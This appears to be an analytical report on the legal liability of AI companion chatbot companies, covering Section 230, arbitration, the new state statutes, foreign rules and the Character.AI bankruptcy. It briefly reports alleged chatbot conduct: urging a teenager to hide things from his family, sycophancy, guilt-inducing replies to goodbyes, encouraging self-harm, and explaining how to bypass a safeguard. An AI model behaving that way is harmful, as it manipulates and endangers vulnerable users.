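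The first leaves little to dispute, because the definition covers systems that let many users reach a server. A companion that runs entirely on the user's phone might be an exception, although the statute also covers some makers of software tools.

Whether a claim treats the company as a publisher depends on the duty the company allegedly broke. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) restates the usual test, under which Section 230 bars a claim if the duty would require the company to monitor other people's content. A duty to check users' ages requires no monitoring of content. A duty to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm does require the company to monitor the chatbot's replies, but those replies are other people's content only if someone other than the company provided them.

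### Who provides a chatbot's reply

The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so more than one party can be the provider of the same text.

| Text behind the claim | Likely provider | Strength of the Section 230 defence |
|---|---|---|
| A reply the model composed | The company, at least in part | Weak |
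| A user's published character description or greeting | The user | Strong, unless the company helped make it harmful |
| A model's reply as a user-made character | The company, and perhaps the character's author | Weak to moderate |
| An accurate quotation from a website | The website's author | Fairly strong |
| A summary of that website | Both, depending on what the model added | Uncertain |

A company's best argument about composed replies is that the model only rearranges text it learned from other people, and that the user's message prompted the reply. The statute's definition of software tools even includes tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". But a novelist also learned to write by reading, and that does not make earlier authors responsible for the novel. If a model writes a new sentence urging a particular teenager not to tell his family, no earlier author provided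 that sentence.

A platform has a better argument for immunity when users make the characters. Suppose someone publishes a character with instructions to praise starvation, and the model does so. The character's creator helped develop the reply, but so did the company that trained the model and generated the words. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The platform would have a stronger defense if the model had copied the creator's harmful sentence than if it had turned a vague description into detailed advice.

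A chatbot that repeats other people's text comes closest to an ordinary Section 230 case. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims that Facebook posts had incited violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, because other people had supplied the posts (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026)). A chatbot that quotes a web page in full is also passing on text someone else supplied, but if it adds that the page's advice is right for this user, that addition is the chatbot maker's own content.

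Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". His wording is loose, because the statute does protect publishers, but only for content that someone else supplied. The widow in the Florida State University case likewise argues that OpenAI is not a "passive repository" for other people's information, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

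OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework", according to Semafor. OpenAI nevertheless argued in the Raine case that the statute blocks the family's claims, according to the news site techyes. Altman's remark does not prevent OpenAI from making that argument, because a court must decide for itself what the statute means.

Conway did not rule on Section 230 in *Garcia*, although some reports treat her order as rejecting that defence. The National Law Review lists it among the questions courts still have to answer, and the issue appears to remain open for chatbots as of early December 2026. The statute's text favours the families when the model composed the reply.

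A company that relies on both free speech and Section 230 also has to be careful, because it helps the first defence to say that the replies express the company's own choices, but the second requires it to say that someone else provided them. Goldman's blog notes that a company can avoid saying who the speaker is by relying on users' right to receive speech. A court can allow a defendant to argue in the alternative, but a judge deciding Section 230 will have to identify who created the words.

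### Design and content in the social media cases

Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of addicting young people. The federal cases are grouped for pretrial proceedings before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California as multidistrict litigation (MDL) No. 3047. In November 2023 she issued an *Order granting and denying in part* the companies' motions to dismiss. She considered the allegedly defective features one at a time, rather than treating each platform as a single product that was either protected or not.

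| Feature | Ruling in the social media cases | Closest feature of a companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Claim can continue | The same |
| Endless feeds and no default limit on sessions | Section 230 bars the claim, because the feature publishes users' posts | Endless conversation, but the company generates the replies |
| Algorithms that recommend posts | Section 230 bars the claim | Recommending characters that users wrote |
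| Timing of notifications about the platform's own content | The First Amendment bars the claim, but Section 230 does not | Unprompted messages from a character |
| Failure to warn of known risks | Claim can continue for now | The same |

The comparison suggests that a companion company would lose much of the protection that Section 230 gives a social network, because the company's own model generates most of the text in an endless conversation, whereas an endless feed displays other people's posts. The notification ruling helps chatbot companies more. If the First Amendment protects a platform's decision about when to send its own messages, a company could argue that it also protects the decision to have a character write, "I've been thinking about you."

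Separating design from content is harder for a companion chatbot than for a social network, where it works reasonably well because engineers build the feed and users write the posts. A chatbot's training shapes both its behaviour and its words, so the free speech dispute will probably centre on traits such as sycophancy and displays of affection.

Higher courts have not yet settled which claims can proceed. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok without deciding whether Gonzalez Rogers had divided the claims correctly. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company a right to avoid being sued, so a company that loses a motion based on the statute must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers had said she was sceptical of the warning claims, which she allowed to continue partly because the law was changing.

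The decision matters to OpenAI because the Ninth Circuit covers California's federal courts, including the one hearing the suit over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams. Even a company with a good Section 230 defence may have to hand over internal records and face a trial before an appeal court considers that defence. Masnick (2026) criticises this result in the Techdirt article *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, arguing that the statute's main benefit was to end weak cases early and cheaply. That concern is more serious for a small forum that hosts other people's posts than for a company whose chatbot generated the disputed words.

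In similar social media litigation in California's state courts, a judge again rejected a Section 230 defence in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). After a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google, Meta argued that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). A companion company would struggle to make that argument about a user who fell in love with its chatbot, because the company's own model wrote the replies.

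### The terms of service argument

Almost every app asks users to accept its terms. A company can argue from them as follows:

1. The user agreed to the terms.
2. The agreement binds the user and anyone who sues over the harm.
3. The terms require arbitration, limit the company's liability, or forbid the use that led to the harm.

An adult who clicks "I agree" beside a clear link to the terms of service has usually made a contract, even without reading them. But California courts, for example, will not enforce a term that excuses a company from its own fraud, intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence. Agreeing to use a chatbot also does not by itself mean accepting a danger that the company never described.

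### When a minor can disown the contract

In most US states, a minor can cancel, or "disaffirm", a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. The adult party cannot cancel because of the minor's age. There are exceptions for necessities such as food and shelter, and states differ on whether a minor who lied about their age keeps the right. In California, if the minor dies, the heirs or the estate's representative can cancel instead, so Adam's parents could use this rule against any term that OpenAI invoked.

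Companies reply that a minor cannot keep the benefits of a service while rejecting its terms. A federal court in Illinois accepted a version of this argument in *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012), holding young users who continued to use the site to a clause about where they could sue. But in *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* (2024), a California appeal court let a young video game player cancel an agreement to arbitrate. A family that wants to cancel should first save the chat logs, then cancel the whole agreement in writing and stop using the account.

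### Arbitration

In arbitration, a private decision-maker hears the case instead of a judge and jury. The hearing is usually confidential, and there is little right of appeal. A company may prefer arbitration because a confidential decision gives other families no precedent or evidence to use. Some arbitration clauses let the arbitrator decide whether the clause itself is valid, so a minor's lawyer needs to challenge that provision specifically.

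A mother who had anonymously sued Character.AI told the Senate in September 2025 that the company had relied on terms her son supposedly accepted at 15, which would have capped its liability at $100, and had forced the family into arbitration (Doe, 2025). This is one side's account. There appears to be no published decision on whether a companion app's arbitration clause binds a child who later rejects it, so cases about games and social media are the best guide.

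Arbitration clauses may also not bind the person who is suing. In California, a wrongful death claim generally belongs to the relatives, who never agreed to the terms, but Florida's Supreme Court has held relatives to a dead person's arbitration agreement. Suzanne Adams's estate is suing over her son's use of ChatGPT, so his acceptance of the terms should not bind her estate. A customer's agreement does not bind a state attorney general either.

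### Age limits and misuse

OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its protections, and the company accuses Adam of breaking them. The terms are some evidence that OpenAI tried to discourage this behaviour. They also show that it expected some users to try it, and foreseeable misuse does not excuse a defective design.

An age limit would not have helped Character.AI's maker against Garcia, because the service accepted users from 13 and Sewell was 14 when he joined. A rule requiring a parent's permission is better evidence for a company if the company asked the parent.

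A jury can still reduce damages because of a user's own conduct. California allows this in strict liability cases as well as negligence cases, but jurors generally compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age. If Adam deliberately defeated a safeguard that would otherwise have worked, OpenAI can argue that it should pay less, but that argument is much weaker if ChatGPT told him how to do it.

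## Meeting the statutes on companion chatbots

Statutes set some of a chatbot company's duties in advance, whereas juries decide after an injury what the company should have done. Several new statutory duties take effect on 1 January 2027.

Suppose a small company runs a companion app open to anyone aged 13 or over. Its characters remember earlier chats, send notifications and can act as a user's boyfriend or girlfriend. The app has users across the United States and in Italy.

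| Law | Main changes to the app | Start date | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | Crisis protocol, reminders that the chatbot is not human | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | AI notice, crisis protocol, break reminders for known minors | 1 January 2026 | People injured by a violation |
| California's Adam's Law, age rule | Determine ages or treat everyone as a child | 1 January 2027 | Public prosecutors |
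| Adam's Law, most other duties | No romance with minors, memory and notifications off by default | 1 July 2027 | Public prosecutors, and harmed children for some duties |
| New York's October 2026 act | Twelve features off for minors, age checks for everyone else who uses them | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general |
| Colorado's HB26-1263 | Age estimates, no rewards for engagement by minors | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general |

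### California's SB 243

The app must already show a clear notice that its characters are artificial if a reasonable person could mistake them for humans. The company may not let its chatbots talk to anyone unless it has a protocol to prevent them from producing suicide or self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must publish details of the protocol and warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

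Under the California law, if the company knows that a user is a minor, the app must disclose that the user is talking to AI and suggest a break at least every three hours. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The law does not ban romantic talk, so it allows a character to play a 14-year-old's boyfriend.

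Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If each missed reminder counts, a teenager whose chatbot failed to give 40 of them could claim $40,000, but would still have to show some injury.

From 1 July 2027, the company must also report each year how many crisis referrals it made, though that number alone does not show whether the referrals helped.

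### Adam's Law: age and default settings

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), a company can either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children.

For people who download the app, the company would mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. Eichen and Leong explain that the operating system collects an age when someone sets up an account and passes on an age bracket. For people who use a web browser, the company would have to meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law allow facial age estimation and identity documents, but reject a user's own statement of age. The age check for app users may therefore be easier to fool, unless the operating system verifies the age entered.

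The second option avoids age checks but makes the app worse for adults. The company would have to switch off romance for everyone and keep the children's default settings, unless it actually knew that a user was an adult.

These are the defaults for children:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in new ones.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A session lasts at most one hour.
- A child can chat for at most two hours a day across all the company's companion chatbots.

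Only a parent can change these settings, and only from an account linked to the child's. The company can turn memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safeguards. The memory rule also exempts information needed to keep a child safe, so the app could keep a note that a child had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

The company must take reasonable measures to stop its characters from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, giving excessive praise or encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The characters also may not discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often. This second rule should cover many of the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that researchers have found in companion apps.

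Adam's Law may leave California with no statutory break reminder for minors in the first half of 2027, unless another provision fills the gap. The law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, and its text does not delay the deletion until the replacement rules start on 1 July 2027. SB 243's crisis protocol, which covers users of all ages, stays in force.

### Adam's Law: crises, risk assessments and audits

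From July 2027, the app must refer a child at risk to a crisis service. If the company decides that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must also notify a linked parent, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. It must not notify a parent if that could put the child in serious danger. A company whose users seldom link their accounts will mostly rely on the crisis line.

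The law also addresses missing chat logs. A company that has notified a parent, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the chats, must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in a form it can export. It may not delete the child's account during that time.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the company must assess the risks to children and reduce those it finds. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. If the company relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. It can assess similar chatbots together, so it probably won't need a separate report for every character. It would probably need a new assessment if a new underlying model materially changed how the characters behaved.

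Larger operators must also arrange an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's annualized revenue was about $64 million in August 2026, so it would be exempt. The exemption covers many of the dedicated companion apps that prompted these laws, though their makers must still carry out risk assessments.

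The audits could also miss bad replies. An auditor must report on the company's policies, controls and tests. A good auditor would also talk to the chatbot, but the law does not expressly require it.

Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently left notifications on for 10,000 Californian children, the maximum would be $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings and the banned behaviour, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. A child who claims only emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. The law has no minimum award like the $1,000 in SB 243.

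### New York's two laws

New York's first companion law applies to users of all ages. Under the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), the app must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. At the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, it must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, though the opening notice is not required more than once a day. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the start date as 5 November 2025. Injured users cannot sue under the law itself, according to the National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*.

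New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law, *S. 9051--B*, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026; LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, so it applies to general-purpose assistants as well as companions.

The law lists twelve unsafe features that a company may not provide to minors:

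1. Suggesting that the chatbot is a human or living character, or has human emotions
2. Implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. Presenting replies as the chatbot's own opinions or as emotional appeals
4. Flattery or sycophancy
5. Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions
6. Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before
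7. Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature
8. Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general adds them by regulation
9. Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
10. Encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help
11. Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety limits
12. Sexually explicit content

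The first two rule out the imaginary app's main product for under-18s. Even a friendly dragon would be a problem because it is a living character. The simplest response is to close the companion to minors in New York and offer them something else, such as a story generator with no character that talks to them.

New York's ban on using old personal information could also weaken suicide prevention. If a 16-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, a safety note that changes the chatbot's reply on Wednesday seems to use health information from an earlier session. California exempts safety information from its memory default, but New York has no such exception. The company could argue that a separate safety program, not the companion, uses the note. The attorney general should settle this by regulation, because the present wording penalises companies for keeping helpful safety notes.

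The act also affects adults, who lose the romantic companion if they refuse every age check. A company can offer the twelve features only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to check. It cannot accept a user's unsupported claim to be an adult. Until detailed regulations are in force, it must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't need a government document or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

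The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the company's profits from violations, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not define a violation. If a court counted each unlawful message as a separate violation, 1,000 messages could cost the company up to $25 million. The law also voids any contract term that waives or limits liability under it, including any in the app's terms of service.

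New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) would have helped families more as introduced, because it let injured people sue. If a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and the user then harmed themselves, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions before they passed the bill.

### Colorado and Utah

The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) describes a similarly broad law, which covers publicly available AI systems that primarily simulate human conversation. From 1 January 2027, companies must estimate users' ages. They may not give known minors points or rewards to encourage engagement, which would probably rule out an affection score like the one xAI gave Ani. They must also take technically feasible steps against sexual content and statements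 that simulate emotional dependence.

Colorado House Democrats, who sponsored the law, say that last duty covers romantic conversation and role-play with minors. The official summary does not mention role-play, so the app's lawyers should check the final wording before they remove every fictional character. Bill Sponsor, a legislation tracker, described violations as deceptive trade practices for the attorney general to pursue.

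Utah's 2025 law covers mental health chatbots, whatever the user's age. It defines these as chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. They must disclose that they are AI, and their makers may not sell users' identifiable health information. A company has a defence against some state-law claims if it keeps and follows a detailed safety policy and files it with the state. An app that offers a character called "therapist" could fall under the law, though the same model playing a girlfriend might not.

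### Congress and attempts to override state law

The GUARD Act would require chatbot companies to verify ages and disclose that users are talking to a machine. It would also restrict companions that simulate relationships with minors and make it a crime to offer sexually explicit chatbots to children. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026. In June it was awaiting a vote by the full Senate.

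The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. That would settle whether AI systems are products, which the *Garcia* order left partly open. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January, they will expire and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

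The House and Senate have also disagreed about children's online safety more broadly. The House passed a package in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless" and that a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, some of them about chatbots.

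A federal law could replace the state rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but this one asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws while exempting those on child safety. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The imaginary company would be unwise to delay its changes in the hope that such a bill passes.

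### The EU, Italy and China

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or social situation to distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause such harm. These bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Training a companion chatbot to isolate lonely teenagers might violate them, though a single message making a user feel guilty for leaving probably would not cause enough harm.

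Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that breaks this rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Act has no general ban on romantic characters for minors, so it requires fewer specific changes to the app than New York's law does.

Italy acted against Replika under data protection law. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no age checks, although Luka said minors could not use the service. If the imaginary app's maker relied on consent to process children's data in Italy, it would also need a parent's consent for any child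 under 14.

China's rules for human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Services must also remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. New York takes a similar position on romantic companions for teenagers, but Chinese regulators' power over chatbots extends well beyond child safety.

### How a violation affects a negligence claim

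Breaking a safety statute can make negligence easier to prove, even if the statute gives the injured person no right to sue. In California, a court presumes that a company was careless if four things are true:

1. It violated a statute.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury.
4. The injured person belonged to the group that the statute protects.

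The company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable company would do to obey the law.

Suppose in August 2027 the app leaves romantic characters enabled for a 15-year-old in California, who falls in love with one and later harms herself. She belongs to the group that Adam's Law protects, and psychological harm and self-harm are among the dangers it addresses. Her lawyers must still prove that the romance contributed to her injury. They would find it much harder to connect a missed break reminder to that injury.

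New York courts generally treat the violation of a state statute that sets a specific duty as negligence in itself. A company could reply that legislators deliberately left enforcement of the October act to the attorney general, and that a private negligence claim based on the act would undo that decision. Legislators removed a right to sue from the original bill, which supports this argument. A family could still bring an ordinary negligence claim that doesn't rely on the act.

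Following the statutes does not fully protect a company from liability. Both California laws state that their duties add to those under other law. A jury can treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but still find that the company should have done more. For example, reminding a child to take a break every three hours would satisfy SB 243 until its rules for minors lapse, but it would not excuse a company that ignored repeated suicidal messages between reminders.

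The risk assessment can help either side. An assessment that identifies a danger and records a sensible remedy is good evidence of care, but one that identifies a danger the company then ignored shows that the harm was foreseeable. A company may therefore be tempted to write a vague assessment, although doing so could break Adam's Law.

### Constitutional challenges

No court appears to have decided whether any of these companion chatbot statutes is constitutional. Companies could challenge them on free speech grounds, and some rules are much more likely than others to survive.

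The requirement to tell users that a chatbot is AI is probably the easiest to defend in court, because the Supreme Court has generally allowed states to make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. Crisis referrals should also be fairly easy to defend, since they add information without changing the rest of the conversation.

Age checks are less certain to be upheld, because *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned pornography, and teenagers have a right to read and hear most other speech. Adam's Law also borrows its age standard from a social media law that NetChoice, a technology trade group, has challenged. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that it was too early to decide whether that law's age checks were valid. Once California's regulations are final, a new challenge could affect both laws.

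New York's bans on opinions, flattery and emotional remarks are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because they depend on what the chatbot says. If its replies count as protected speech, the state will probably have to show that the bans are narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. The research on companion chatbots has a similar weakness, with few trials that include minors. New York would have better evidence for banning chatbots from encouraging self-harm than for banning them from giving an opinion of a film.

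The wording of the laws could also cause trouble. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". New York bans flattery without defining it, whereas California bans praise that is excessive for the context. A chatbot tutor that writes "Good work!" probably complies with California's rule, but a cautious company might remove the phrase because of New York's.

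### What the rules protect and what they cost

Supporters think the chatbots' design is dangerous and that notices and crisis numbers are therefore not enough. Sacha Haworth, director of the advocacy group The Tech Oversight Project (2026), blamed chatbots for driving young people to self-harm, disordered eating and suicide. More than 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed the bill. Haworth also praised it because lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates had written it, not the industry. Her concern about industry influence was fair, since *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies were trying to exempt some of their main products from state rules.

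Opponents object most strongly to the age checks. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo on an earlier version of New York's bill, argued that the bill would make every user, including adults, prove their age. The final act still requires this for any service that offers the twelve features. Privacy matters more here than on most websites because a leak linking people's identities to their intimate chats could be very damaging. New York reduces that risk by requiring companies to delete age-check data immediately.

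The same memo argued that pupils from poorer families would suffer if companies withdrew AI tools that these pupils use in place of private tutors. The act does not ban tutoring, but companies could still withdraw the tools because its exemptions are narrow and its fines are high. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), an analysis for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, favors parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. It warns that different state rules could complicate compliance without protecting children much. The imaginary company's separate approaches to memory for California and New York are an example.

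California's protective defaults improve on parental controls alone because they also cover teenagers whose parents never link an account. But some teenagers use a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Judiciary Committee, accepts that companions can offer support and comfort as well as cause harm. California's law tells companies not to encourage emotional reliance, but it expressly allows chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. New York's act has no similar clause. A teenager who asks a chatbot for help needs a kind, useful reply, but a company worried about a $25,000 penalty may train it to give only a phone number.

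## Getting a remedy: settlements, penalties and bankruptcy

A family or state that wins money in court still has to collect it. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so anyone with a claim against the company now has to share its remaining money with other creditors.

### What each remedy does

Compensatory damages cover a claimant's losses, such as medical bills or the loss of a child's company. A jury can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. A civil penalty normally goes to the state that sued. A court can also issue an injunction, which orders a defendant to stop doing something or to take a step such as adding an age check.

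Regulators sometimes make a company delete data and even the models it trained on that data. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed with the FTC to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without parental consent. The Consumer Federation of America raised model deletion in a letter to the judge in Character.AI's bankruptcy, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026).

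| Remedy | Effect for the injured person | Effect for future users |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Money, if the defendant can pay | The company has a reason to change, but may prefer to pay |
| Civil penalty | Usually none | The same, if the penalty is large enough |
| Ordered design change | None for past harm | Direct protection for as long as someone enforces the order |
| Deletion of chats | More privacy, but possibly lost evidence | Nobody can use those chats for advertising or training |
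| Deletion of a model | Little | The company loses what it gained from the data, but the next model may be no safer |

An order to change the product's design is usually the remedy that helps future users most. Deleting data needs careful timing, because a family may need the chat logs to prove its case.

### The Garcia settlement

Megan Garcia settled with Character.AI's maker and Google in January 2026. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that Character.AI settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide early that year. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not public, including how much she received, how the defendants divided the cost, and whether they promised to change the app.

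The timing of payment also matters. If Character.AI's maker still owed Garcia money when it filed for bankruptcy in October, she became one of its creditors. A bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed, a period that began here on 14 July. A lump sum paid in the spring would fall outside that period.

The settlement is a poor guide to what other claims are worth. A company may pay to avoid publicity or a damaging precedent, and a family may accept less to avoid years of litigation.

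### The sums in the Meta cases

The 2026 cases against Meta give a better idea of how large remedies can be. In March, a Los Angeles jury awarded one young woman $6 million against Meta and Google over social media addiction, half of it in punitive damages. The same week, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta in the state's child safety case. In August, Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion.

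Only the Los Angeles award is based on one person's injury. New Mexico's figure was calculated by multiplying a penalty by thousands of violations, and the $18 billion settlement resolved claims by governments across the country. Meta can also afford such sums. Its settlement with the states is about 400 times the cash bidders have offered for Character.AI's assets.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

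Character.AI's maker filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company also cited its high costs in court papers, Bot Mutiny reported.

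The lawsuits contributed to Character.ai's bankruptcy but were probably not its main cause. The company said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Those problems also put off potential buyers. A bank that the company hired in August 2025 approached about 28 parties, who said the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. The bank obtained one offer, which proved unworkable (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*).

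| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2026 | The company files for bankruptcy |
| 13 October | It signs a $20 million agreement with Disney |
| 4 November | The court approves rules for an auction |
| 14 November | The company picks Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as opening bidder for the app, at $10 million plus some of its debts |
| 1 December | The auction takes place |
| 2 December | The company announces Disney and Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidders |
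| 7 and 8 December | Scheduled court hearing on whether to approve the sales |
| About 31 December | The company's target for completing them |

Disney's $20 million buys a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. It also buys certain legal claims the company holds against others, but not the families' claims against the company. The licence covers code for training and safety but no user data or finished models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. Disney also planned to hire most of the staff.

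Smirks and Pangs bid for the app, the brand and the AI models. Character.ai valued the bid at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the same cash figure. If the sale falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app for $22.5 million plus non-cash items.

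Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI's maker chose it as opening bidder. The company asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy, Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The judge accepted Smirks and Pangs only on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Users and regulators had good reason to want the name, since the buyer would hold millions of private conversations.

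### Lawsuits during a bankruptcy

When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops most lawsuits and debt collection against it. A family can file a claim in the bankruptcy or ask the judge to lift the stay so its lawsuit can continue. If the parties cannot agree on what a death or injury claim is worth, a federal district court holds the trial instead of the bankruptcy court.

Bankruptcy's pause on lawsuits does not stop governments from enforcing safety or consumer protection laws. A state can continue its case, win an injunction and have a court set the penalty, but it must collect the money through the bankruptcy, like other creditors. Kentucky can therefore pursue its allegations, as can Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine, which went to court in May 2026 over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

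The exception helps future users more than injured ones. An injunction can still change how the app works, but a penalty adds another creditor when the company already owes more than it can easily pay.

### How much money there is

The two winning bids in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale include $44.7 million in cash, which would not cover the company's debts even before any deductions. The company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026), and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also puts its debts above $50 million.

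Disney had already paid $7.5 million of its $20 million before the bankruptcy, so the sales would bring in only $37.2 million of new money. Before paying ordinary creditors, the company must pay the lawyers and bankers working on the bankruptcy, and certain wages and taxes. It must also pay lenders with collateral first, up to the collateral's value. The last row of the table assumes these payments come to $15 million.

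| Cash for creditors | Paid per dollar if debts are $50 million | Paid per dollar if debts are $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $44.7 million, both bids in full | 89 cents | 45 cents |
| $37.2 million, new money only | 74 cents | 37 cents |
| $22.2 million, after assumed costs and priority claims | 44 cents | 22 cents |

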